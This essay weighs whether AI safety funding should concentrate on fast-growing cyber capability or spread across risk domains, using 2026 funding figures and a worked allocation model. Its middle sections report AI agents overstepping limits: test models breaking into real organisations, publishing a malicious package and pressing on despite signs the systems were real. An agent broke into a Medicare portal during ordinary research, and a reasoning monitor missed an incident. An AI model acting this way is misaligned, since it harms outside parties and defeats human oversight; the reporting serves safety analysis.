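# Should AI safety work follow the fastest-growing capability or spread across risks?

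## How safety effort is divided among AI risks

AI safety work aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through research, testing and building defences. An AI system might help an attacker break into a hospital's computers, help someone make a dangerous virus, sway millions of voters, or act against the wishes of the people who run it. Each of these risks has its own specialists, and money spent on one can't be spent on the others.

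Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend over the next three years on reducing the risks of AI-enabled cyberattacks and large-scale persuasion. Suppose also that AI models' measured ability at cyberattack doubles every few months, while their persuasion scores have barely moved for two years. The funder could put nearly everything into cyberattack, where the danger seems to be arriving soonest. It could keep substantial programmes in both, because new training methods, new kinds of data or better tools around a model might cause persuasion ability to start improving again. Or it could pay for a small team in each and hold back the rest until the need is clearer. People who fund and carry out safety work disagree about which option is best, and much of the disagreement is over factual questions about how AI capabilities grow and how quickly anyone can build a defence.

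### The terms of the choice

A *risk domain* is a kind of harm with its own experts and defences. Biological weapons are one example. Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, runs a separate fund for them with its own managing director, programme officers and researchers. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* reports that the fund has given more than 140 grants and $260 million. Cyberattack, large-scale persuasion and loss of control over AI systems are other domains. Loss of control means that a system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot readily stop it.

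The *growth rate* of a capability is how fast some measurement of it improves, and researchers often express it as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. It therefore grows eightfold in a year if its doubling time is four months, but only about 40% if its doubling time is two years.

The quantity that doubles is often a *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model that succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer four hours has a 50% time horizon of four hours. Its 80% time horizon is shorter because the model has to be more reliable. Many tests in other domains give only a percentage of correct answers, which cannot keep doubling, so growth rates are harder to compare across domains than within one.

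A *stalled capability* is one whose measured scores have stopped rising or rise very slowly. If three successive models score 41%, 42% and 42% on a test of planning laboratory work, that capability has stalled, at least as far as the test can detect. Scores that flatten out near 100% are different, because the test has no harder questions left. A *revival* is renewed fast growth after a stall. It might come from post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from its main body of data, or from scaffolding, which is the software, tools and computing budget that developers give a model to help it finish tasks.

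Defences also take time to build. *Lead time* runs from the decision to build expertise or a defence to the day it gives protection. In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats early and speed up vaccines and treatments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). Its lead time began with the decision to fund it and ends when something the laboratory has built could help contain a real outbreak. *Warning time* runs from the first clear sign that a capability is growing to the point at which it becomes dangerous. A funder can safely wait for that sign only if the lead time is shorter than the warning time. If a defence takes three years to build and the warning time is one year, a funder who waits will have the defence two years after the capability becomes dangerous.

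A *diversified portfolio* divides money and people so that several risk domains get substantial effort at once. A funder with $100 million would have one if it put $50 million into safety work on cyberattacks, $30 million into work on biological risks and $20 million into work on persuasion. Putting $98 million into one domain and $1 million into each of the other two would hardly qualify.

### Who decides, and what they can move

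Philanthropic funders provide money the fastest. Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The grant will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), waited six weeks between its first conversation with the funder and confirmation of a far larger grant, according to its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

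AI companies decide how many of their researchers to put on each danger. They can also open their models to outside defenders at fairly short notice, because they already run those models. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced such a programme for people who protect essential services from cyberattack, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. One of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, and the company had faced closer scrutiny since, according to The Straits Times in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Other companies largely let applicants choose which risks to work on. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety work on models that anyone can download. Its suggested topics include cyber defence,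 filtering hazardous training data, and models that learn to cheat their own tests.

Budgets and recruitment mostly determine how fast governments can act. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, argues that philanthropy should build safeguards because government will not move as fast, and points out that the state AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep their staff. *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (TNW, 2026) reports these remarks and gives an example that supports them. Redwood Research, which is funded by philanthropy, was one of the two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Berger is not a neutral source, since he leads the organisation that funded Redwood's grant. But Britain's planned AI biosecurity laboratory does illustrate the slower pace of government.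 The government announced it without naming a director, site or start date (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*), and a laboratory that handles dangerous organisms can take years to set up.

Individual researchers also divide safety effort when they choose a doctoral topic or a job, and their choices may be the hardest to reverse. A virologist's years of training, for example, may be of little use against software attacks. This makes it harder for funders to find people. Coefficient Giving says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. Grant recipients face the same constraint, and about a third of Resolution's grant depends on a combination of successful hiring and computing needs. A funder can approve a grant in weeks, but the recipient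 then needs months to recruit, which limits how quickly effort can shift from one domain to another.

### The money in 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants came to $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Both categories about doubled between 2024 and 2025, so biosecurity stayed at 15 or 16% of their combined total.

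The British government divides its funding more evenly across risks. The security measures in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) include £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for the new laboratory. Another £120 million goes to the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests new AI systems. Cyber defence gets £130 million, with £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. About 40% of this £415 million is for biology and 31% for cyber defence. The rest goes to the institute, whose testing covers more than one domain. Koopman (2026) gives a figure of more than £700 million in *Budget 2026*, but it is less informative because it combines AI safety with support for British technology firms.

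The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, also spreads its effort across several risks. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba names four areas for its programme on AI risks: biology, cybersecurity, the safety of the models themselves, and the effects of AI on young people. When he wrote, the foundation was completing more than $130 million of grants under that programme. Across all its work, which includes research on diseases, it approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months of 2026 and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

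That gap between approval and payment is one reason to read large announcements with care. Another is that many of them consist of computing power or access to models, with little or no cash.

| Commitment in 2026 | Stated amount | What it consists of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution | up to $160 million | $108 million base; $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs | Resolution |
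| British government to the AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | public funding, over a period not yet stated | Stan |
| OpenAI and Anthropic to the same laboratory | up to £200 million | computing and model credits, access to models, technical support | Cabinet Office |
| OpenAI to defenders of essential services | $1 billion | subsidised access to its cyber models, training, technical support, partnerships | OpenAI |
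| Nvidia to British AI safety research | $250 million | computing power | Stan |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes, over eight months | $1 billion | approved commitments, of which it has paid several hundred million | 凤凰网 |

Credits are useful to a laboratory that needs to run models, and in principle a team can move them from one domain to another overnight. However, they cannot be spent on salaries or equipment, and the company that issues them sets the price at which they are counted. The government's "up to £300mn" combines £200 million of credits with £100 million of public money, so it is a poor guide to how many biologists the laboratory can employ.

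Much larger sums exist only as shares or promises. The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in OpenAI stock and rights to more, but awarded only about $41 million in grants that year, according to a New York Times report excerpted by Slashdot in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving, only some of which would go to AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe made a similar estimate by assuming that about $370 billion of charitable assets would pay out 10% a year.

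All of this depends on the price of AI companies' shares. TNW concludes that a fall in those prices would shrink the budget for checking AI systems just when the case for checking them grew stronger. Spreading grants over several risk domains therefore gives no protection against a fall in funding if every grant depends on the same few companies. A reserve held in AI shares would have the same weakness.

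### What the choice turns on

How to divide safety effort among risks is a separate question from how much to spend on safety in total. Coefficient Giving, for example, more than doubled its spending between 2024 and 2025 but kept almost the same balance between AI safety and biosecurity. A bigger budget makes the choice between risks easier, but the choice will remain as long as skilled people are scarce.

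The other is how severe each risk is. An engineered pandemic might kill far more people than a wave of cyberattacks, even if the relevant AI capability had not improved for years. A capability's growth rate is relevant to when a danger may arrive, but not to how many people it would hurt. A sensible funder would consider both, along with what an extra dollar can accomplish in each domain. The narrower dispute here is how much the speed of a capability's recent growth should determine where the next dollar or researcher goes, given some view of how bad each harm would be.

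The answer depends on four questions of fact. The first is whether growth rates persist, since a doubling time measures only past growth. If the domain that grows fastest one year usually grows fastest the next, a funder can estimate when each danger will arrive and address them in that order. If the ranking keeps changing, funding that follows it will tend to arrive late.

The division of effort also depends on whether stalled capabilities start improving again, how often, and how abruptly. A domain that stays flat for a decade needs little more than monitoring, but one where scores could start rising rapidly after a single change in post-training needs much more. Funders have to decide before they know which kind of domain they are dealing with.

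If a competent team can form within a few months of the first warning, leaving a domain almost unstaffed does little harm. The longer expertise takes to build, the earlier the work has to begin, and in some domains that may mean starting before measurements give any cause for alarm.

Finally, AI capabilities and human skills may both carry over from one domain to another. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic early warning and tests AI models for biological risks, says in *Building a three day early warning* that measured capabilities on cyber and biology tasks grow together. If that holds generally, fast growth in one domain is a warning about the others, and a domain that looks stalled may only be lagging. A funder who counts on moving people between domains also needs to know whether their skills transfer, such as whether someone who has learned to test a model's hacking ability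 can test its knowledge of pathogens.

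## The case for concentrating on the fastest-growing capability

Someone who wants to put most safety money into the fastest-growing capability can argue as follows:

1. An AI capability causes serious harm once it passes some dangerous level, so harm comes first in whichever domain passes its level first.
2. Nobody can observe that date in advance, and the best available guide to it is how fast each capability is growing now.
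3. Defences against a capability that already works meet real systems and real attacks, so their builders quickly find out whether they help.
4. Effort should therefore move to the domain where capability is growing fastest, and move again if another domain overtakes it.

How soon a capability becomes dangerous depends on its current level as well as its growth rate. If a capability stands at level C, becomes dangerous at level T and doubles every d months, it becomes dangerous after d × log₂(T/C) months. Suppose danger begins at a time horizon of 16 hours. A capability with a one-hour horizon that doubles every four months needs four doublings, which take 16 months. A capability with an eight-hour horizon that doubles every 12 months needs only one doubling, so it becomes dangerous four months earlier. A funder who looked at growth alone would prepare for these two dangers in the wrong order.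 The argument is therefore better made about capabilities that are both growing fast and already close to dangerous. Identifying them requires an estimate of T, which growth curves don't provide.

### Cyberattack in 2026

Cyberattack is the usual example because it seems to meet both conditions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the doubling time for cyber tasks at months, not years. It also describes tests of a newer version of the model on two simulated company networks. The model completed a 32-step attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts and finished the other, which no model had solved before,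 in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside, so the results are weak evidence of how it would fare against a company with an alert security team. The institute nonetheless sees "a critical window to build resilience" and says now is the time to invest in strong security baselines.

Some American officials have made a similar case. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on 17 November, they told the Director of National Intelligence that AI was making software weaknesses easier to find and exploit and that "our defenses are not keeping pace". Their first example was PHP, software that runs millions of websites. AI had found serious, decades-old flaws in it, and governments and companies had shut down their sites to patch them. The officials wanted a national effort, beginning with AI tools that continuously find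 weaknesses, write and test fixes, and block attacks.

Nicholas Carlini, a security specialist at Anthropic, partly supports concentrating on the fastest-growing capability in *Are large language models worth it?* (2025). Carlini argues that which risks matter most depends largely on how good the models will get, and Carlini's own work has shifted accordingly. Two or three years earlier, nearly all of Carlini's time went to established problems such as images altered to fool a classifier. About half now goes to risks Carlini would once have called science fiction, including models that automate the exploitation of software. But asked which harms researchers should focus on, Carlini answers "all of them", and adds that people are not interchangeable between problems.

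It is also less clear that cyberattack is growing fastest than advocates of concentrating on it suggest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found rapid improvement in every domain tested. Success on simplified self-replication tasks, where a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In biology, people without scientific training who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A funder can't compare these percentages and odds with the doubling time used for cyberattack, so cyberattack may look fastest partly because its measure is the best suited to showing speed.

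Even a funder who is sure about the domain can focus on the wrong capability within it. CSIS calls the fear of autonomous AI attacks understandable but "misplaced", and argues that the urgent problem is generative AI speeding up the attack methods criminals already use. If CSIS is right, allocating money based on the most impressive test results could leave most actual attacks unaddressed.

### What the break-ins show

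On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach. In each case the model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a practice machine to retrieve hidden information. It had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

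That last detail is probably the best evidence for urgency, because it means a model can already get into a real company undetected, without a criminal behind it. It is much weaker evidence that fast-growing capability caused the problem. The models found no complex flaws and relied on basic techniques that have worked for decades, such as exploiting weak passwords. They also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Properly isolated test machines would have prevented all of it, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a national cyber defence programme.

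In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which added a fourth incident from January, and changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It now found that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The first explanation also doesn't account for a separate British test, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the same model took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

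This makes it harder to say which risk domain the incidents belong to, and therefore which work to prioritise. Anthropic had seen the same kind of self-serving reasoning in a business simulation, where another of its models justified fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. A funder could take the break-ins as a reason to strengthen cyber defence or to study why models disregard signs that they should stop. The second reading, which places the incidents closer to loss of control, seems at least as well supported.

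The breach of an Australian government portal supports the same conclusion, because nobody had set the agent a hacking exercise. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics body, turned to the portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and broke in. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Agency staff found the email the next day in a routine check of a public inbox and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

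The case shows that an agent doing ordinary office research can break into a government system, and that the news can take almost three months to reach the people who run it. The harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of runs, so it is little evidence of how often such incidents happen. The obvious lesson is that companies should have to notify victims within days, a rule that would be worth having whichever capability was growing fastest.

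AI companies caused all of these incidents by accident, whereas deliberate misuse is spread across more domains. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anyone using recorded incidents to guide spending would have to consider several domains.

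### Quick feedback

The argument from feedback is stronger, and it doesn't depend on growth rates persisting. Carlini points out that it is trivial to tell whether an attack on software has succeeded. CyberGym, a test built at Berkeley, measures whether models can find known weaknesses in about a thousand programs. The best model scored around 13% when the test came out in 2025, and later that year Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 66% with thirty tries at each program. Carlini considers the thirty tries fair, since an attacker can also keep trying until something works. Defenders benefit from clear feedback too, because they can repeat an attack after installing a fix to see whether it still works.

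Anthropic's response to its own incidents shows how fast this work can go. By September it had built a test that recreated the Mythos 5 situation and run newer models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the original break-ins. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. So within weeks Anthropic had found a specific fault to repair. By contrast, a team building defences against an engineered pandemic can't release a pathogen to test its detectors.

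This kind of feedback has limits. Anthropic is cautious about the 30% figure because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. Anthropic had also failed to anticipate the incidents in its testing before release. With quick feedback, a team can learn how well a defence handles attacks that someone has thought to try, but a team that chooses problems for their quick feedback could neglect the others.

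In *Anthropic Mythos*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank argues that buyers should require each cyber defence product to close gaps in detection at least as fast as attackers' abilities grow, rather than judge products by their features. This use of growth rates is sensible even for someone who rejects the wider argument, because it sets a standard for a defence that the funder has already decided to pay for.

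### Support for concrete threats, and the cost of speculative ones

Organisations reassign people quickly when a threat is visible. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that after the incidents, Anthropic announced it was seconding 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security. Few grant programmes could hire that many engineers in a year.

They also attract politicians who agree on little else. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, jointly wrote to the White House asking for a coordinated approach to AI safety and cyber threats (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Tantum Collins, who worked on AI policy at the White House, calls information security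 a rare AI issue that unifies everyone. In Australia, the Medicare breach led to a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies, and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

Governments have also organised their testing around concrete dangers, though not only the fastest-growing one. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the minister responsible, Peter Kyle (2025), said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The American testing centre promises to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But attention to these dangers doesn't reliably bring the capacity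 to test for them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the American centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, in a year when senators from both parties were asking for more.

Advocates of concentration add that speculative domains can absorb money for years without producing anything that works. Carlini's experience partly supports this. Carlini spent about eight years on subtly altered images that make a classifier label a cat as guacamole, and now says that people didn't have to worry much about this particular attack, though the research taught the field a good deal. Carlini also admits to not knowing how to do effective research on the risk that misaligned AI kills everyone. The Brown University Data Science Institute (2025), in a reply to Carlini, objects that work on long-term risks already gets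 more funding and support than work on present harms.

The evidence for waste is thin, however. The Brown reply discusses how the two kinds of research share money, but does not measure what either has achieved. Carlini's change of view also weakens the argument, because automated exploitation was among the risks Carlini used to regard as science fiction. A funder who refused to pay for speculative work a few years ago would have rejected research on what is now the leading example of an urgent domain.

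### Does the next dollar do less where everyone is going?

Other funders can also see which capabilities are growing quickly. Cyber defence attracted a $1 billion commitment from OpenAI and £130 million from the British government in 2026, and philanthropists are watching too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from May 2026, opens with Mythos Preview before describing dozens of philanthropists who hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars. This matters because existing funding can reduce the value of the next dollar. In a simple model where each doubling of a domain's budget brings the same additional benefit, that value is proportional to the domain's importance divided by the money already in it. A domain that is twice as important as another but has ten times the funding then gets only a fifth as much benefit from the next dollar.

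Parts of cyber defence may have reached that stage. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of an American policy institute, concludes that finding weaknesses is no longer the constraint. The shortage is now of people to confirm that reported flaws are real, volunteers and staff to maintain the software, and organisations able to install the fixes. Another grant for an AI system that finds flaws might only add to the backlog of flaws waiting to be confirmed and fixed.

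Those who favour concentration can reply that this is a reason to spend elsewhere within the domain. A commentary in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, argues that AI companies have limited incentives to protect the public, and that many of the most urgent fixes have nothing to do with AI. The Senate letter says that organisations can take weeks or months to test and install a patch across connected systems. Money for a hospital's patching may even become more valuable as other funders pay for finding flaws, because each discovery gives the hospital something to fix and, once public, shows attackers where to look. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues for giving defenders access to the best models together with a way to rank and repair the flaws they find.

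This reply succeeds, but it gives up part of the original argument. The hospital deserves the money because the danger is real and few others are paying to reduce it. Growth in the capability helped identify the danger, but it doesn't show what other funders have neglected. A funder who considers neglect within cyber defence has no good reason to ignore it in persuasion or biology.

### Does a follower always arrive too late?

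A funder who follows growth can only act after growth has begun, and the capability keeps growing while the defence is being developed. The faster the capability doubles, the further it gets before the defence is ready, so the delay does the most harm in the fast-growing domains that the funder chooses.

Supporters of concentration reply that there was plenty of warning about AI's cyberattack capability, and that late help can still be useful. Anthropic began regular cyber tests in February 2025 with a set of 40 exercises, 14 months before it announced Mythos. The British institute saw success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rise from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% on average by late 2025. Attacks also continue for years after they become possible, so a defence that misses the first wave can protect against later ones. Even a short delay matters more to people who expect very powerful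 AI soon and think work done now is unusually effective.

Anyone following the fastest-growing capability can also shorten the delay by deciding in advance what evidence would justify moving. Carlini recommends writing if-then statements before the evidence arrives, so that nobody has to spend time changing their mind when it does. For instance, a funder could commit to releasing $20 million if a model completes a given attack on a defended network. This would avoid months of argument, though it wouldn't make the defence faster to build.

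Responding after a capability begins to accelerate may be enough in cyber defence, at least for software protections, since Anthropic added new monitors and tests within weeks of finding its first incidents. Replacing a hospital's old computer systems takes much longer, and so does training a virologist. A funder who had moved all their money to work on cyberattacks would have to start that training after a biological capability had begun to accelerate.

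## The case for spreading effort across risk domains

A funder could avoid that late start by paying for some virologists all along, even while cyber defence seems to offer more for the money. People who want to spread safety effort think this is usually worth doing. They argue that nobody can reliably predict which capability will become dangerous next, and that the first few teams in a neglected domain reduce expected harm by more than another team in a crowded one. The second argument is considerably stronger.

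### Bets on methods and bets on risks

An early version of the argument concerned research methods, not kinds of harm. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, noted that researchers were trying to make future AI systems safe without knowing how those systems would work. Those who expected future systems to resemble current ones ran experiments on current systems, while the others leaned towards theory. Researchers also disagreed about whether to define concepts such as "harm" explicitly or have a system learn them from human feedback. Krakovna wanted different teams to work under different assumptions, so that at least some of the assumptions would turn out to be right. By this standard, a research programme is more valuable if nobody else shares its assumptions. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work was controversial but rested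 on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

The expected growth in funding has revived the idea of spreading effort across risks. In April 2026, *Manifund Essay Prize* (Austin, 2026) announced a prize for essays on how to manage a "coming torrent of funding". (Manifund is a platform for charitable grants.) Some people in this debate argue that as money goes from scarce to plentiful, the main danger shifts from paying for the wrong things to missing good work that doesn't fit a funder's usual way of judging proposals. They recommend funding projects that would not all fail for the same reason, and would accept a lower typical return from a set of grants that holds up in more possible futures.

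This reasoning works well for different approaches to one problem, where a single success may be enough. Suppose three approaches each have a 20% chance of working. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If all three succeed or fail together because they rest on the same assumption, the probability is only 20%.

Risk domains differ from approaches within a domain, because a perfect defence against cyberattack leaves people just as exposed to an engineered virus. A funder who works on both is trying to reduce the sum of two expected losses, and that sum doesn't depend on whether the two dangers tend to occur together, unless one disaster would make the other worse. The argument for uncorrelated bets is therefore a good reason to fund several approaches within a domain, but it gives little guidance on how to divide money between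 domains.

### Why a funder is not an investor

Investors usually diversify to make their returns less variable. They accept a somewhat lower average return because losing all their savings would hurt them more than doubling their savings would help. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) argued that philanthropists have less reason to be so cautious. The funder Karnofsky co-founded, now called Coefficient Giving, takes the same view in its current policy statement, also titled *Worldview Diversification*. The statement argues that philanthropy has no equivalent of bankruptcy, so a funder can accept a high risk of achieving nothing in exchange for a higher expected benefit.

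Without that caution, the usual reason for diversifying disappears. The economist Steven Landsburg argued in 1997 that if a donor's first dollar does the most good at one charity, the second dollar should go there too, and so should every later dollar. Uncertainty about which cause is best doesn't change the conclusion. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* finds that if each extra dollar does as much good as the last, a funder should average over the uncertainty and give everything to the cause with the best average. For example, a funder who thinks the chance of some danger is equally likely to be 10% or 30% can use 20%.

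Civilisation can collapse even if a foundation can't go bankrupt, and a funder should include that possibility in its estimate of damage. If an engineered pandemic could end civilisation, the funder should count it as an enormous loss and spend accordingly, which might mean putting nearly everything into biosecurity. Fear of catastrophe is therefore not a reliable reason to spread effort across risks.

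Coefficient Giving's main argument for diversifying is moral. It divides money between helping people and helping animals, for example, partly because it sees no neutral scale for comparing them. This argument is weaker for choosing among AI risks, because most of them threaten human lives and livelihoods. It may still apply to persuasion, since it is hard to say how many deaths would be as bad as the loss of free elections.

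The better argument for spreading effort is that extra money does less good as a domain receives more funding. For this reason, EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification*, which summarises Landsburg's argument for giving to a single charity, makes an exception for very large gifts and very small charities. Tomasik (2013) similarly advises donors to concentrate their giving when a charity is large and can easily expand, and to spread it among small start-ups. Much AI safety work is closer to the start-ups, and the largest funders have enough money to fund all the best opportunities in a domain.

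### A worked example with two domains

The following numbers are purely illustrative. A funder has a budget of 10 units. Domain A has a fast-growing capability and domain B a stalled one. Each would cause damage of 100 if its capability became dangerous and nobody had prepared. The chance of that happening is pA = 0.6 in A and pB in B, where pB depends largely on how likely the stalled capability is to revive. Spending x units in a domain multiplies its expected loss by e^(−x/5), so each unit removes about 18% of the loss that remains. If A gets x units and B gets the rest, the total expected loss is:

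100 × pA × e^(−x/5) + 100 × pB × e^(−(10−x)/5)

At the best split, the last bit of money does equal good in both domains, because otherwise the funder could gain by moving some of it. Setting the two marginal benefits equal and solving for x gives the best spending on A:

x = 5 + 2.5 × ln(pA/pB)

| Chance that B becomes dangerous (pB) | Best spending on B | Expected loss, everything on A | Expected loss, best split | Expected loss, even split |
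|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 23.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 18.1 | 18.0 | 25.8 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 28.1 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 31.2 | 33.1 |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 44.1 |

If pB is 0.1, hedging saves almost nothing, because the first unit spent on B would prevent a loss of 1.8, the same as the tenth unit spent on A. If pB is 0.3, the first unit spent on B prevents a loss of 5.4, three times as much, and the best split reduces the total loss from 38.1 to 31.2. Once A is more than about 7.4 times as likely as B to become dangerous, the best split puts everything into A.

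The example does not support dividing money equally as a matter of principle. At pB = 0.2, an even split is worse than ignoring B altogether. It is also not enough to show that work on B would be worthwhile if B were the only danger. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several catastrophes can't assess them one at a time, and that it should not necessarily avert all of them even if each would pass a cost-benefit test alone. In the example, at pB = 0.05, the first unit spent on B would prevent a loss of 0.9, which could easily justify its cost, but the same unit would prevent twice as much loss if spent on A.

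Severity affects the formula in the same way as probability. If B would cause twice as much damage as A, a 10% chance of B counts as a 20% chance in the table. A stalled biological capability could therefore deserve a substantial share of effort even if it seemed unlikely to start advancing again.

The budget also matters. The ratio at which B drops out is e^(budget/5), which rises from 7.4 with a budget of 10 to about 55 with a budget of 20. At pB = 0.1, where hedging made almost no difference with the smaller budget, the larger one should put 5.5 units into B. That reduces the expected loss to 6.6, compared with 11.1 if everything goes to A. This supports part of what advocates of spreading say about abundant funding, without any claim about correlation. It also fits Coefficient Giving's advice that smaller donors can reasonably stay within one area while large ones divide their money.

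Quick feedback is one of the better arguments for concentrating on cyber defence, but it can also be a reason to spend more elsewhere. Suppose feedback makes money twice as effective in A, so that spending x there multiplies the loss by e^(−x/2.5). At pB = 0.3, B's best share then rises from 3.3 units to 4.4, because the funder needs less money to deal with most of the danger in A and the rest does more good in B. When the budget is very small, though, greater effectiveness in A can favour concentrating there.

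### How quickly do returns fall?

Karnofsky offered a rough intuition that in areas such as farm animal welfare or the risks of advanced AI, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has enough money for ten causes, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. If returns fall at that rate, putting everything into the best cause achieves 10 units of good (5 × 2), while dividing the money equally achieves 14 (5 + 9). Concentrating would do more good only if the best cause were more than nine times as good as each of the others. This result depends on how fast returns fall, and the evidence for any particular rate is weak. Karnofsky accepts that a large enough difference between causes outweighs diminishing returns, and points to cash transfers to poor people as a case where returns hardly fall at all.

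Karnofsky also considers how badly mistaken a funder's estimates might be. If one of the ten causes is really worth 1,000 but nobody knows which, a funder who spreads money evenly is certain to support it. A funder who puts everything into one cause has about a one-in-ten chance of choosing it and, on Karnofsky's assumption, would do only twice as much good there with ten times the money. The expected benefit from that cause is therefore 1,000 for the funder who spreads and 200 for the one who concentrates. This argument depends as much on diminishing returns as on uncertainty, because if ten times the money did ten times the good, both funders would expect 1,000.

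Karnofsky's guess dates from 2016, when tens of millions of dollars a year seemed enough to fund the best opportunities in such a field. Coefficient Giving alone now commits several times as much to AI safety and related work, so returns may already have fallen a long way. But the field now has many more organisations that can use the money, so the old threshold probably no longer applies.

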